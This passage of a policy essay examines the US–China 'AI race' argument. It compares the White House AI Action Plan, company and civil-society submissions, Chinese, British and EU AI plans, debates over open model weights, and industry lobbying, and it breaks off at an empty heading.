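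In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, Nathan Lambert, who helped write a submission for the research institute Ai2, welcomed the passage. He thought it called for more investment in open models for the right reasons, but that the executive branch had few ways to bring that investment about. He also attributed the shortage of American open models to how little companies earn from releasing them. If he is right, a supportive environment will not change much, because low earnings, rather than a lack of permission, held the companies back.

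One way the government could support open models was to buy them. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that the plan does not encourage federal agencies to use them. This is odd, since the plan lists governments with sensitive data among the natural users. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had suggested using procurement rules to promote open models two years earlier.

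The plan addresses the foreign side of the argument in its section on diplomacy, which proposes exporting the American technology stack. Export packages can contain closed models as well as open ones, so the aim of spreading American technology does not by itself favour openness.

### Civilian agencies and the military

In the part on civilian agencies, the White House plan justifies AI on grounds of efficiency and does not mention an adversary. It says AI can speed up slow manual processes and make it easier for people to deal with the government. It proposes that agencies share tools and staff, and that a common "procurement toolbox" let any agency choose among several models. It also calls for every federal employee whose work could benefit from frontier language models to have access to them, with training, as far as practicable.

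Competition had nevertheless affected civilian agencies through the rules on their use of AI. The drafters credited OMB with already reducing "onerous rules" from the Biden years, meaning the two memoranda that Trump had told it to revise for the sake of dominance. The rules were therefore loosened in pursuit of leadership, even though the reasons for using AI were domestic.

In the defence section, the drafters argued that the United States must "aggressively adopt AI" in its armed forces to keep its "global military preeminence". In the same sentence they required that its use be secure and reliable. Preeminence is a rank, so this reason needs a rival. The recommendations that follow are more ordinary. The drafters wanted the Department of Defense to:

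- identify the AI skills it needs and train people in them
- set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems
- list work processes to automate, and switch to the automated version permanently "as quickly as practicable" once it succeeds
- sign agreements that give it priority access to private computing power in a national emergency
- turn the country's senior military colleges into centres of AI research and teaching

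A large company might do most of this with no enemy in mind. The exception is the emergency access to computing, which the drafters wanted for use during "a significant conflict". CSET also singled it out, in a section it found to be mostly about talent and processes.

The comparison with adversaries is in another section, which is mainly about American industry's slow adoption of AI. There the White House asked the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to assess regularly how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries' security services have adopted AI tools, and to adapt their own adoption programmes to the results. Rivals' use of AI would then directly influence how fast American forces deploy it.

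An honest assessment might show that a rival is further behind than people fear, as in the missile race of the 1950s. But adoption is a poor measure of military strength, because a country that rushed unreliable systems into use would score well, and a competitor that tried to match its score would repeat the mistake. The drafters also did not say whether the United States could slow down if it found itself ahead.

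The plan sometimes uses rivalry to argue for safety measures. It calls for the government to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, partly because the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. It also calls for data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable states, and for research into how AI systems work internally, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. This differs from Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

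### OpenAI's proposals

Companies wrote to the White House four months before the plan came out. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and listed four strategic advantages China has. He said China can marshal resources quickly and can spread its AI through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. He also said it benefits from state AI laws in the United States and from limits on the use of copyrighted data in democratic countries.

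The last two advantages are American and allied laws that OpenAI wanted to change or avoid. OpenAI also links each of the four advantages to one of its proposals: China's resources to a request for infrastructure, Belt and Road to export promotion, state laws to preemption (federal law overriding state law), and copyright limits to a broad right to train on copyrighted works. The table covers these four, government adoption, and OpenAI's remarks on open models.

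| What OpenAI proposed | The role China plays | Would it stand without China? |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption.** Companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state laws on frontier model security. | State laws burden American companies but are harder to enforce against Chinese ones. | Mostly. Companies would still want one set of rules in place of many. That is a reason for a national standard, but not for a voluntary one. |
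| **Export policy.** The government sorts countries into three tiers, promotes American AI in the top tier and bars the bottom tier from it. | China is the main country in the bottom tier and the competing supplier everywhere else. | Only in part. Export promotion would stand as ordinary trade policy, but the bottom tier would lose its purpose. |
| **Copyright.** The government protects training on copyrighted works as fair use. | Chinese developers will use the same data whatever the law. | The legal argument would stand, since it concerns what models do with the works. The national security argument would not. |
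| **Infrastructure.** The government offers tax credits and loans, speeds up permits, and supports power lines and training. | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that the Chinese Communist Party supports. | Mostly, on the strength of jobs and electricity supply. A proposed national security waiver from environmental review needs a rival. |
| **Government adoption.** Agencies approve, test and buy AI tools faster, and pay for custom models for national security. | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military. | Yes for civilian tools. Some of the custom models presuppose adversaries. |
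| **Open models.** Developers in friendly countries can easily get American open models. | China offers these developers an alternative. | Not on the reasons given, though the usual case for open models would support it. |

OpenAI (2025), the company's public summary of the letter, names China in four of its five main proposals. The exception is the proposal on export policy, which depends on China most.

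The reverse happens with government adoption. The summary gives China's targets as the reason for urgency, but in the detailed chapter Lehane never named China. He complained that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial standards, with no clear evidence that the federal process protects government data better. This is a good argument if the figures are right, and officials can check them without any information about China.

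On preemption, Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in American states that year. A state would plausibly struggle to enforce such laws against a Chinese developer whose model people download. But his example of a state law on frontier model security, California's SB 1047, never took effect because the governor vetoed it in 2024. Bills that legislators have only introduced do not slow anyone down, so the count is weak evidence of how much American law helps China.

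Lehane used China most heavily on copyright. If Chinese developers have free access to data and American companies lack fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Even if this is true, it supports access to the data, not free access. Congress could let developers train on any published work and require them to pay for it, much as American law lets musicians record their own versions of other people's songs for a set fee. American companies would then have the same data as their Chinese competitors. The price is open to debate, but Lehane did not discuss paying at all. News publishers and authors were suing OpenAI over its training data at the time, so the company had a large stake in the question.

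The letter has no separate proposal on open models. Lehane raised them in the export section, where he called the choice between open and closed models a false one. "We need both", he wrote, so that other countries build on "American rails". He gave none of the usual reasons for open models that the White House later put first.

### Submissions that relied less on the rival

Some letters responding to the same request for comments make little use of China. AI Alliance (2025), a coalition that IBM and Meta launched, argued that open models raise productivity, increase competition and cost small businesses less. It asked the government to choose open models "whenever feasible" when buying AI, which the White House left out of the plan. The four-page letter mentions China only in a quotation from Kratsios and in footnotes. The coalition still wrote about American leadership, and it opposed export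 controls on open models partly because, it argued, adversaries would develop their own AI anyway.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, asked for safeguards on government AI. CDT (2025) counted 2,133 uses of AI that federal agencies reported for 2024, three times as many as the year before. It warned that agencies could waste money on tools that do not work, wrongly deny people benefits, or send the police after the wrong person. Its remedies include testing before and after deployment, public notice when AI affects someone in a high-risk setting, a right to appeal, and disclosure to accused people if AI helped produce the evidence. None of these reasons or remedies involves a rival.

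When CDT turned to open models, however, it did invoke foreign rivals. After describing the models' benefits for research, adoption and competition, it warned that restrictions would "cede leadership in the open model ecosystem to foreign adversaries", and that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors. The two parts of the letter may differ because China is an obvious alternative supplier of open models but has no bearing on whether an American agency should test a system before using it to decide who gets benefits.

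Some organizations also invoke a rival to argue for safeguards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) puts building trust in American AI alongside a plan to "deny advantages to adversaries". Anthropic makes this kind of argument at greater length and reaches a conclusion about open weights that CDT and Meta reject.

### Publish the weights or guard them?

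In a March filing to the Commerce Department, Meta (2024) argued for open models with reasons that don't depend on a rival: international development goals, breakthroughs in health and science, and better public services. In an open letter that July, quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Zuckerberg responded to people who want models kept closed so that China cannot get them. He wrote that "this will not work" and would only disadvantage the United States and its allies, because adversaries are good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive.

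In November 2024 Meta offered its Llama models to American defence and security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, described uses ranging from sorting aircraft maintenance documents to planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. He predicted that a worldwide open-source standard for AI would emerge whether or not the United States took part, as had happened with the operating systems Linux and Android. He concluded that it would be better for the standard to be American.

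Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* noted that Meta's offer of Llama to the Pentagon departed from the company's own acceptable use policy. The offer came days after reports that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model. The episode shows that such a policy can do little once the weights are public. American contractors waited for Meta's permission, but the Chinese researchers used the model without it, and giving Llama to the Pentagon did not end their access.

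Anthropic (2025) started from much the same premise about China but asked for the opposite. In a letter sent a week before OpenAI's, the company recommended tighter controls on chips and "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". It also wanted the government to test powerful foreign and domestic models for security risks. One of its reasons was the release of DeepSeek's R1, which had answered most of Anthropic's test questions about making biological weapons.

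Zuckerberg and Anthropic agree that spies can steal models. Zuckerberg concluded that keeping models closed is futile, while Anthropic concluded that companies need much better security. They therefore disagree partly about whether a company can guard its weights against a determined state, because if it cannot, closing a model mainly keeps it from friendly users.

Compromise on any single model is hard. CDT points out that restricting the export of open weights amounts to banning their publication, since anything on the open internet is available in China. OpenAI's "we need both" works only if companies publish some models and keep others closed. The most natural dividing line, as with misuse, is whether an equally good Chinese model is already public. Publishing a model much better than any public Chinese one gives away the lead that all these companies wanted to protect.

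The argument also depends on what a country gains when others build on its open models. Clegg's own examples, Linux and Android, are not encouraging. American companies had great influence over both systems, but China also benefited from them. Chinese companies use Linux, and Chinese manufacturers have sold enormous numbers of Android phones. Widespread use may still bring the United States customers for related services and familiarity with its tools. That would be a commercial gain, but well short of the global dominance that Trump made official policy.

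The White House encouraged models that anyone in the world can download, and in the same plan promised to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". One could reconcile these aims by controlling chips but not weights, since running a large model for many users still takes a lot of hardware. But Anthropic, in discussing theft, observed that a trained model is the product of the computing power that export controls deny to China. The point applies at least as well to publication, because a developer who downloads the weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips used for it.

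Each company's conclusion also suited its business. Meta gave its models away, and Anthropic sold access to closed ones. Both may still have been sincere, because people who believe in openness may choose to work at a company that practises it. But the pattern shows that the premise about China is not enough to settle whether models should be open.

### What stated reasons can show

Documents like these are good evidence of which reasons their writers expected to persuade readers, but much weaker evidence of why anyone made a decision. The government had asked for comments on how to achieve a policy of dominance, so even a respondent who cared nothing about China would have had good reason to mention it. Respondents used the government's vocabulary. OpenAI quoted the policy at the top of its letter, Anthropic wrote of maintaining "America's dominance and leadership", and CDT began with "America's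 global leadership on AI" before making a case about rights.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI rules, found that industry commenters cited less evidence than other groups, except for individuals whose comments contained little information. The industry commenters cited mostly websites. Civil society organisations cited each type of evidence at two to three times the rate of businesses. The study treats the comments as a record of what the industry is willing to say in writing, which may differ from what its lobbyists tell officials in private.

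Similarities between the letters and the plan do not prove influence either. Anthropic observed in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. But CSET reports that more than 10,000 people and organisations responded, so almost any recommendation would match something one of them had asked for.

The plan's omissions are more informative. A significant number of respondents, including Google, argued that the United States needs skilled immigrants to keep its advantage in AI talent. That race argument is as good as any in the plan, yet CSET found nothing about immigration there. The drafters also cited China's growing grid to argue for more American electricity, but they included geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion among the new sources to pursue and left out solar and wind. Trump's supporters were divided over skilled immigration,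 and the drafters had promised to reject "radical climate dogma". Competition with China was evidently not enough to get a policy into the plan when the administration had other reasons to avoid it.

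## What China, Europe and Britain say they are competing for

The premise of the race argument is that the rival has the same goal. For many American executives and some officials that goal is AGI, but the Chinese government's plans hardly mention it. The plans are mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and making chips whose supply the United States cannot cut off.

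Official plans are only part of the evidence about China. Some of its leading companies want to build AGI, and one of them might come close regardless of what the government intends.

### China's plans

The most detailed plan for using AI is the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI+. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are loose, since smart devices include phones, cars and household gadgets. They are also for use within China, so China could meet them without any other country falling behind. AI+ also promises to "take the lead" in integrating AI with the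 six fields, which in translation could mean ahead of other countries or of the rest of the Chinese economy.

China's plan calls for government offices to use AI to work out what people need, arrange services before they ask and handle the paperwork from start to finish. It sets no numerical target for this, only the aim that AI's role in public governance should be "significantly enhanced" by 2027. The same part of the plan covers public security and the governance of cyberspace, which in China includes censorship. Meeting these goals may therefore improve public services and also increase surveillance.

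The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published three days after the White House released its own plan, names no rival. It calls AI "an international public good" and asks for "global solidarity". It also says public bodies should become "leaders and pacesetters" in using and governing AI, with regular safety assessments of the systems they deploy. The plan is weaker evidence of China's aims than AI+, because it was addressed to foreign governments and China gave up little by sounding cooperative. China would also be the main beneficiary if other countries followed the plan's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" such as export controls. Xi Jinping took a similar line at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he presented China as a collaborator, according to *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan,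 2026).

Chinese leaders write differently for their own officials. China's *15th Five-Year Plan*, adopted in March 2026, sets priorities until 2030. The economist Martin Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He also found military metaphors and talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He thought this strikingly similar to the American plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and spread.

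The plan refers briefly to AGI in a passage on algorithms, where the drafters encouraged work on AI agents and robots and called for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, read less into it. The Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind, and the government's 2026 work report didn't mention AGI. Costigan considered the phrase the plan's only near-mention of AGI, but the drafters also proposed a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" in a box on brain research. Neither passage includes a date or a budget.

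The drafters were far more forceful about chips. They called for "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes such measures as support for a bid to lead the world in AI and other fields. That overstates the link, because AI is not on the list, although chips matter to it. The drafters wanted government agencies to deploy large language models in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner".

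The plan reads like a development programme on AI adoption but like a campaign on chips, and this unevenness may explain why readers disagree about its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese developers were doing, while researchers whom MIT FutureTech cites noticed an air of confidence.

The test applied to the American documents was to remove the rival and see which proposals still have a reason. It gives a similar result here. Better hospitals and more productive factories would be worth having even if the United States did not exist, but the push for a complete domestic chip industry would lose much of its urgency. China began that push decades ago. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that two rounds of American restrictions had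 kicked it "into high gear". The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer of its chips, and the Biden administration later imposed chip controls. American officials adopted these measures to stay ahead of China, but the measures also gave China a stronger reason to compete. This is better evidence that competitive measures can intensify a race than any anecdote about speeches, though it concerns what governments did rather than what they said.

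China also has military aims for AI. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned systems. China can compete hard in this area without trying to build AGI.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI. They want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy, and Chinese industry as a whole is concentrating on three things:

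- **Efficiency.** Developers try to get more out of limited computing power, for example with models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, or that store numbers less precisely.
- **Adoption.** Many companies publish their weights, which makes their models cheap to use and adapt.
- **Physical uses.** Companies build AI into cars, phones, drones and robots, where China's manufacturing helps. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

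Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the technology analyst Selina Xu reached much the same view in a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology. Xu noted that AI+ does not mention AGI. Sheehan said export controls had left China with a limited number of advanced chips. A government determined to reach AGI first would gather them in one place, he argued, but Beijing was telling local officials across the country to subsidise applications, which use up chips.

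Sheehan cautioned that the strength of this evidence depends on how many chips AGI would take, and he did not rule out a hidden data centre in western China. Xu thought that smuggling enough chips would attract the attention of intelligence agencies or of Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the advanced ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in September 2025, likewise found no sign of a Manhattan-type project. They added that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and doubted that current methods could reach it.

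Later events strengthened Sheehan's argument. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), a commentary by Chan, reports that when the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by the spring of 2026. Leaders who believed that AGI was a year or two away, and that the winner would stay ahead for good, would surely have bought every chip they could. The import limits are therefore good evidence against a short race to AGI, though they are compatible with a long one in which China first makes sure that nobody can cut off its supply of chips.

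The main weakness of the case is that China's approach may reflect what it can afford more than what it wants. Chan acknowledges both causes. A company that cannot buy a huge cluster of chips will naturally talk about efficiency. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

If scarcity is the main cause, China's aims could change as its chip industry grows. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. Manufacturers were aiming to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Without the best lithography machines, however, they waste many chips and pay more for each. Chan calls the effort "Manhattan Project-like". The American commission that recommended a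 Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI feared that China would reach AGI first, but China's closest equivalent is its semiconductor programme.

Company leaders are more ambitious than officials. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to build AGI, and Sheehan thinks Liang's views on computing power resemble those of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, also talks about AGI. In the Brookings commentary, Chan describes the two men as exceptions, but his newsletter, High Capacity, reports that many of China's top private-sector AI leaders openly and often discuss pursuing AGI. The newsletter's account makes it harder to say that China as a whole isn't interested in AGI.

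These leaders could also change the government's mind. Sheehan traced the ideas in Chinese AI regulations to the people who first proposed them, and found that senior leaders seldom decide the details. When officials were preparing rules on deepfakes, the technology company Tencent published reports promoting the broader and more flattering term "deep synthesis", which the regulation then used in its title. Companies might use similar influence to persuade officials to take AGI more seriously. So far, however, DeepSeek has had to work within the government's priorities and the country's supply of chips.

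The evidence on what Chinese companies can build gives Americans more reason to worry. In April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in both countries, put the gap at two to three months. Caixin reported that Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models as of March 2026. Distillation from American models may explain part of China's progress, but Chan thinks it doesn't explain all of it, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese companies also publish technical advances that American researchers recognise as real.

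A developer can build a strong model without aiming at AGI. But China's lack of an official AGI programme does not show that it is far from AGI, because building a cheap model that can write software and run long tasks involves much of the same work. A cautious American official could therefore accept everything Sheehan says about the Chinese government's intentions and still plan for the possibility that a Chinese company will build AGI.

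China's intentions affect how much the United States needs to hurry. If the Chinese government is mainly trying to modernise its economy, an American delay of a few months for testing is unlikely to give China global dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the race to AGI is really among American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Amodei's figures on the companies' leads fit that view.

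Graylin describes the mismatch as a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch hares alone. In his account, the United States is chasing a stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by putting AI to practical use. He recommends that both countries hunt hares for now and pursue the stag together later. But the analogy assumes, rather than shows, that neither country could build superintelligence alone, and nobody knows of anything that would stop one from doing so. Cooperation may be necessary to build it *safely*, which is a good but separate reason for Graylin's advice.

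People who doubt that China is racing to AGI can still make the race argument. Chan headed part of his testimony "How America Can Win in AI" and suggested financial or other incentives for American companies to publish open models, because the shortage of strong ones "cedes a critical channel for global diffusion to Chinese models". Publishing weights helps a country compete for worldwide use, which Chan treats as the goal, but in a race to AGI it mainly helps the country that is behind. The race argument for open models is therefore most convincing when the speaker does not expect AGI to decide the contest.

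### Why both governments want open models

*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, compares the American and Chinese AI action plans. Both governments call for open models, though in different ways and in different detail. Daniels and Dohmen see these models as an increasingly important source of soft power, meaning influence through attraction instead of force, and describe the American position as a shift away from closed models. To counter the influence China hopes to gain, they recommend more support for American open models, recalibrated export controls, and incentives for companies to use permissive licences.

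The reasons for supporting open models in American and Chinese official texts overlap more than the rivalry would suggest. Officials in both countries expected open models to help researchers and smaller users, but they differed on the international benefits. The White House wanted models "founded on American values" to become world standards. China's diplomats offered open source as a way to save other countries money, avoid duplicated investment and help poorer countries catch up. The offer is generous, but it would also bring Chinese technology to many users.

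Chinese officials speak more frankly about this at home. In AI+, they asked for "internationally influential" open-source projects. CSET's translation of a related policy, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. This is as much a leadership goal as American dominance, but it requires fewer countries to lose, since others can use and improve what the leader publishes.

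China also has a reason to support open models that does not apply to the United States, which is that its government wants hardware and software that do not depend on American suppliers. Models that anyone can adapt to Chinese chips help with this. But China has not committed to keeping everything open. Its diplomats asked for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves room to keep other technology closed, and Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan would not stop a company such as Alibaba from closing its models.

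The methods also differ. The White House left publication to companies and mostly offered researchers better access to computing. The State Council proposed rewards, with universities counting open-source contributions towards students' course credit and staff recognition. Neither government ordered companies to publish. The evidence for whether their encouragement made a difference is what companies later released.

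Each government can now cite the other's support for open models as a reason for its own. Developers in Europe or Africa may well benefit, since they can choose between two sets of free models. But safety may get little attention in such a contest. Chorzempa observes that both governments favour open-source AI "despite safety risks", and each can argue that if it restricted its own models, developers would use the other's instead.

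### Britain and the European Union

Countries that do not expect to come first more often warn of depending on others than of losing. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the British government in January 2025, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations. In a foreword, the technology secretary warned that Britain risked falling behind China and the United States, Britain's closest ally.

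Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He proposed a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI by 2030 and a unit to help build "national champions", British companies strong enough to give the country some influence over how AI develops. For public services he recommended "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which officials look for useful tools, test them quickly and extend the ones that work. This recommendation doesn't depend on international competition, since a health service has the same reason to adopt a good tool whichever country leads in AI. Unlike China, Clifford did not set a percentage target. This has an advantage, because an official with a quota to meet may keep a tool that fails its pilot.

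Open models bear directly on Clifford's worry about dependence, though they were not a main theme for him. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) calls the American move towards open-source AI a surprise and a possible opportunity for middle powers like Britain. A British agency that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep using it if relations with Washington worsen. The agency would still need chips, and neither the model's developer nor its licence can guarantee their supply.

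The European Commission is more willing to talk about a race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, rejected the idea that Europe had already lost to the United States and China and said global leadership was "still up for grabs". The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published in April, aimed to make Europe a leading continent in AI. Its most expensive proposal was up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, financed from a €20 billion fund. The gigafactories would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies more than its dependence on American technology, because the best chips come from American designers.

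Open models have a larger role in the Apply AI strategy, which the Commission published that October to speed up adoption in industry and the public sector. It encouraged organisations to consider AI first when looking for solutions, and public bodies to "buy European", with a focus on open-source AI. The preferences for European and open-source AI can conflict. A public body that wants control can get most of it by running any good open model itself, including an American or Chinese one, while buying a closed European model would still help build a European industry. Only an open European model serves both purposes, and an agency that insists on one may have to accept a weaker product.

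The Europeans and the British use some of the same words as Washington to describe a different problem. Their main risk is relying on a foreign supplier for something essential. An American victory over China would not remove that risk, and might make it worse by leaving them with only one supplier. Open weights are attractive because they do not tie users to the country that publishes them, which also makes the benefit to that country uncertain.

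### Older fears of China

In "Yellow Techno-Peril", a 2024 article in Big Data and Society, Kerry McInerney of the University of Cambridge argued that American talk of an AI arms race revives older racial fears of China. The title refers to the "Yellow Peril", a nineteenth-century Western fantasy in which hordes of East Asians threatened to overrun white civilisation. In the modern version, the threat is technological and the AI race is a clash between civilisations with incompatible values.

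Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, told Wall Street analysts on a call that "we are at war with China". Povolny grants that the values built into AI models deserve discussion. DeepSeek's R1, for example, would not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. But when Povolny tried Google's Gemini in January 2025, it listed Xi Jinping's human rights abuses but refused to answer similar questions about Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. The two cases are not equivalent, because Chinese law requires censorship, while Google was following its own policy, which it later changed. Still, both give users reason to check what any model leaves out, wherever it comes from.

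The obvious reply is that criticising a government is different from fearing a people. CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, points to the Chinese government's use of AI in what it calls crimes against humanity against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. The victims are Chinese citizens, and the concern about the government's conduct would apply equally to any other government that did the same.

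The reply is right, but it defends only arguments that are about conduct. Evidence of repression in Xinjiang is a good reason not to sell surveillance equipment to the police there, but it doesn't justify treating a Chinese start-up as an arm of the state without looking at what the company does. Sheehan's research shows how many people outside the leadership shape Chinese AI. Nor does the evidence justify weaker privacy rules for American companies at home. The AI Now Institute's *China in Global Tech Discourse* similarly argues that talk of an arms race is used to deflect calls for restraint, and that both Chinese and American actors should be held accountable for violating rights. Someone who objects to AI surveillance because of what it does to people has the same reason to object when an American agency buys it.

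## From lobbying to decisions: cases in which the argument was used

American officials act on their beliefs about the Chinese government's aims, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Technology companies have spent years and a lot of money trying to influence those beliefs. Their efforts are easy to show, but it is much harder to show that they changed any official's decision.

### Who promoted the argument

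*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces in detail how technology companies used the race with China to pursue export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's companion article in Transformer, which draws heavily on the paper, sets executives' statements, donations and career moves beside the policies that governments adopted.

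Liu finds that the government listened to different groups under each president. Under Biden, they included Eric Schmidt's organisations, the research centres CSET and RAND, and Anthropic. The policy was to keep advanced chips from China. Under Trump, they have been investors and companies close to the White House, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The policy has been light regulation and sales abroad.

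This method can show who made the argument and who had access to officials, but not what the officials would have done otherwise. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 while the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI were pressing for more, but generals may have wanted the money anyway. In one of Liu's own anecdotes, the argument failed. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of government dollars to match it. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

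Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". That year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, also ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two more super PACs. Such committees can advertise on any subject that might move voters, so the amounts they raise do not measure spending on the race argument.

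Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, has paired praise for AI with fears about China, according to a WIRED investigation in May 2026. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, cited the investigation in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) to argue that Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat. The outlet has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although the reporting it cites is American.

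By September 2026 some promoters of AI were using the rivalry with China to attack their critics personally. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that there is a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy" about it is China. David Sacks pointed out that China has no comparable "doomer" groups, his word for people who warn of catastrophe from AI, and took this as a sign that the American campaign for a pause was manufactured. A simpler explanation for their absence is that the Chinese government restricts most kinds of public campaigning. And even if China is pleased when Americans oppose a data centre, the centre may still raise its neighbours' electricity bills.

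Several people sympathetic to the argument now hold office. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance worked for an investment firm founded by Peter Thiel, who put $15 million behind Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Appointments like these give an industry access, but they are weak evidence that it persuaded the president, who tends to appoint people who already agree with him. The donations to Trump's inauguration are even weaker evidence, since the eight donors Liu names gave $1 million each, together about 3% of the $239 million total.

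### Belief and interest

The critics also have positions and funders. Ó hÉigeartaigh had called the race largely a fiction before the paper came out, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as writing that many who promote it "stand to benefit from it directly". Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, Liu discloses, is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The same foundation has supported some of those who made the race argument. It funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that Liu credits with influencing Biden's policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

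None of this shows that anyone was insincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and soon after started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gave him a financial interest in his forecast, but starting it is also what someone who believed the forecast would do. The same is true of companies that seek Pentagon contracts.

 

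Politicians who don't sell AI also make the argument. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who has co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus, worries about taking humans out of decisions to kill. But he told a conference in May 2026 that if only Americans had to keep a "human in the loop", the Chinese system would win every time, as CyberScoop reported in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. This fits He and Heeks's finding that officials and commentators did much to spread the idea of an AI cold war.

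### Privacy and antitrust bills

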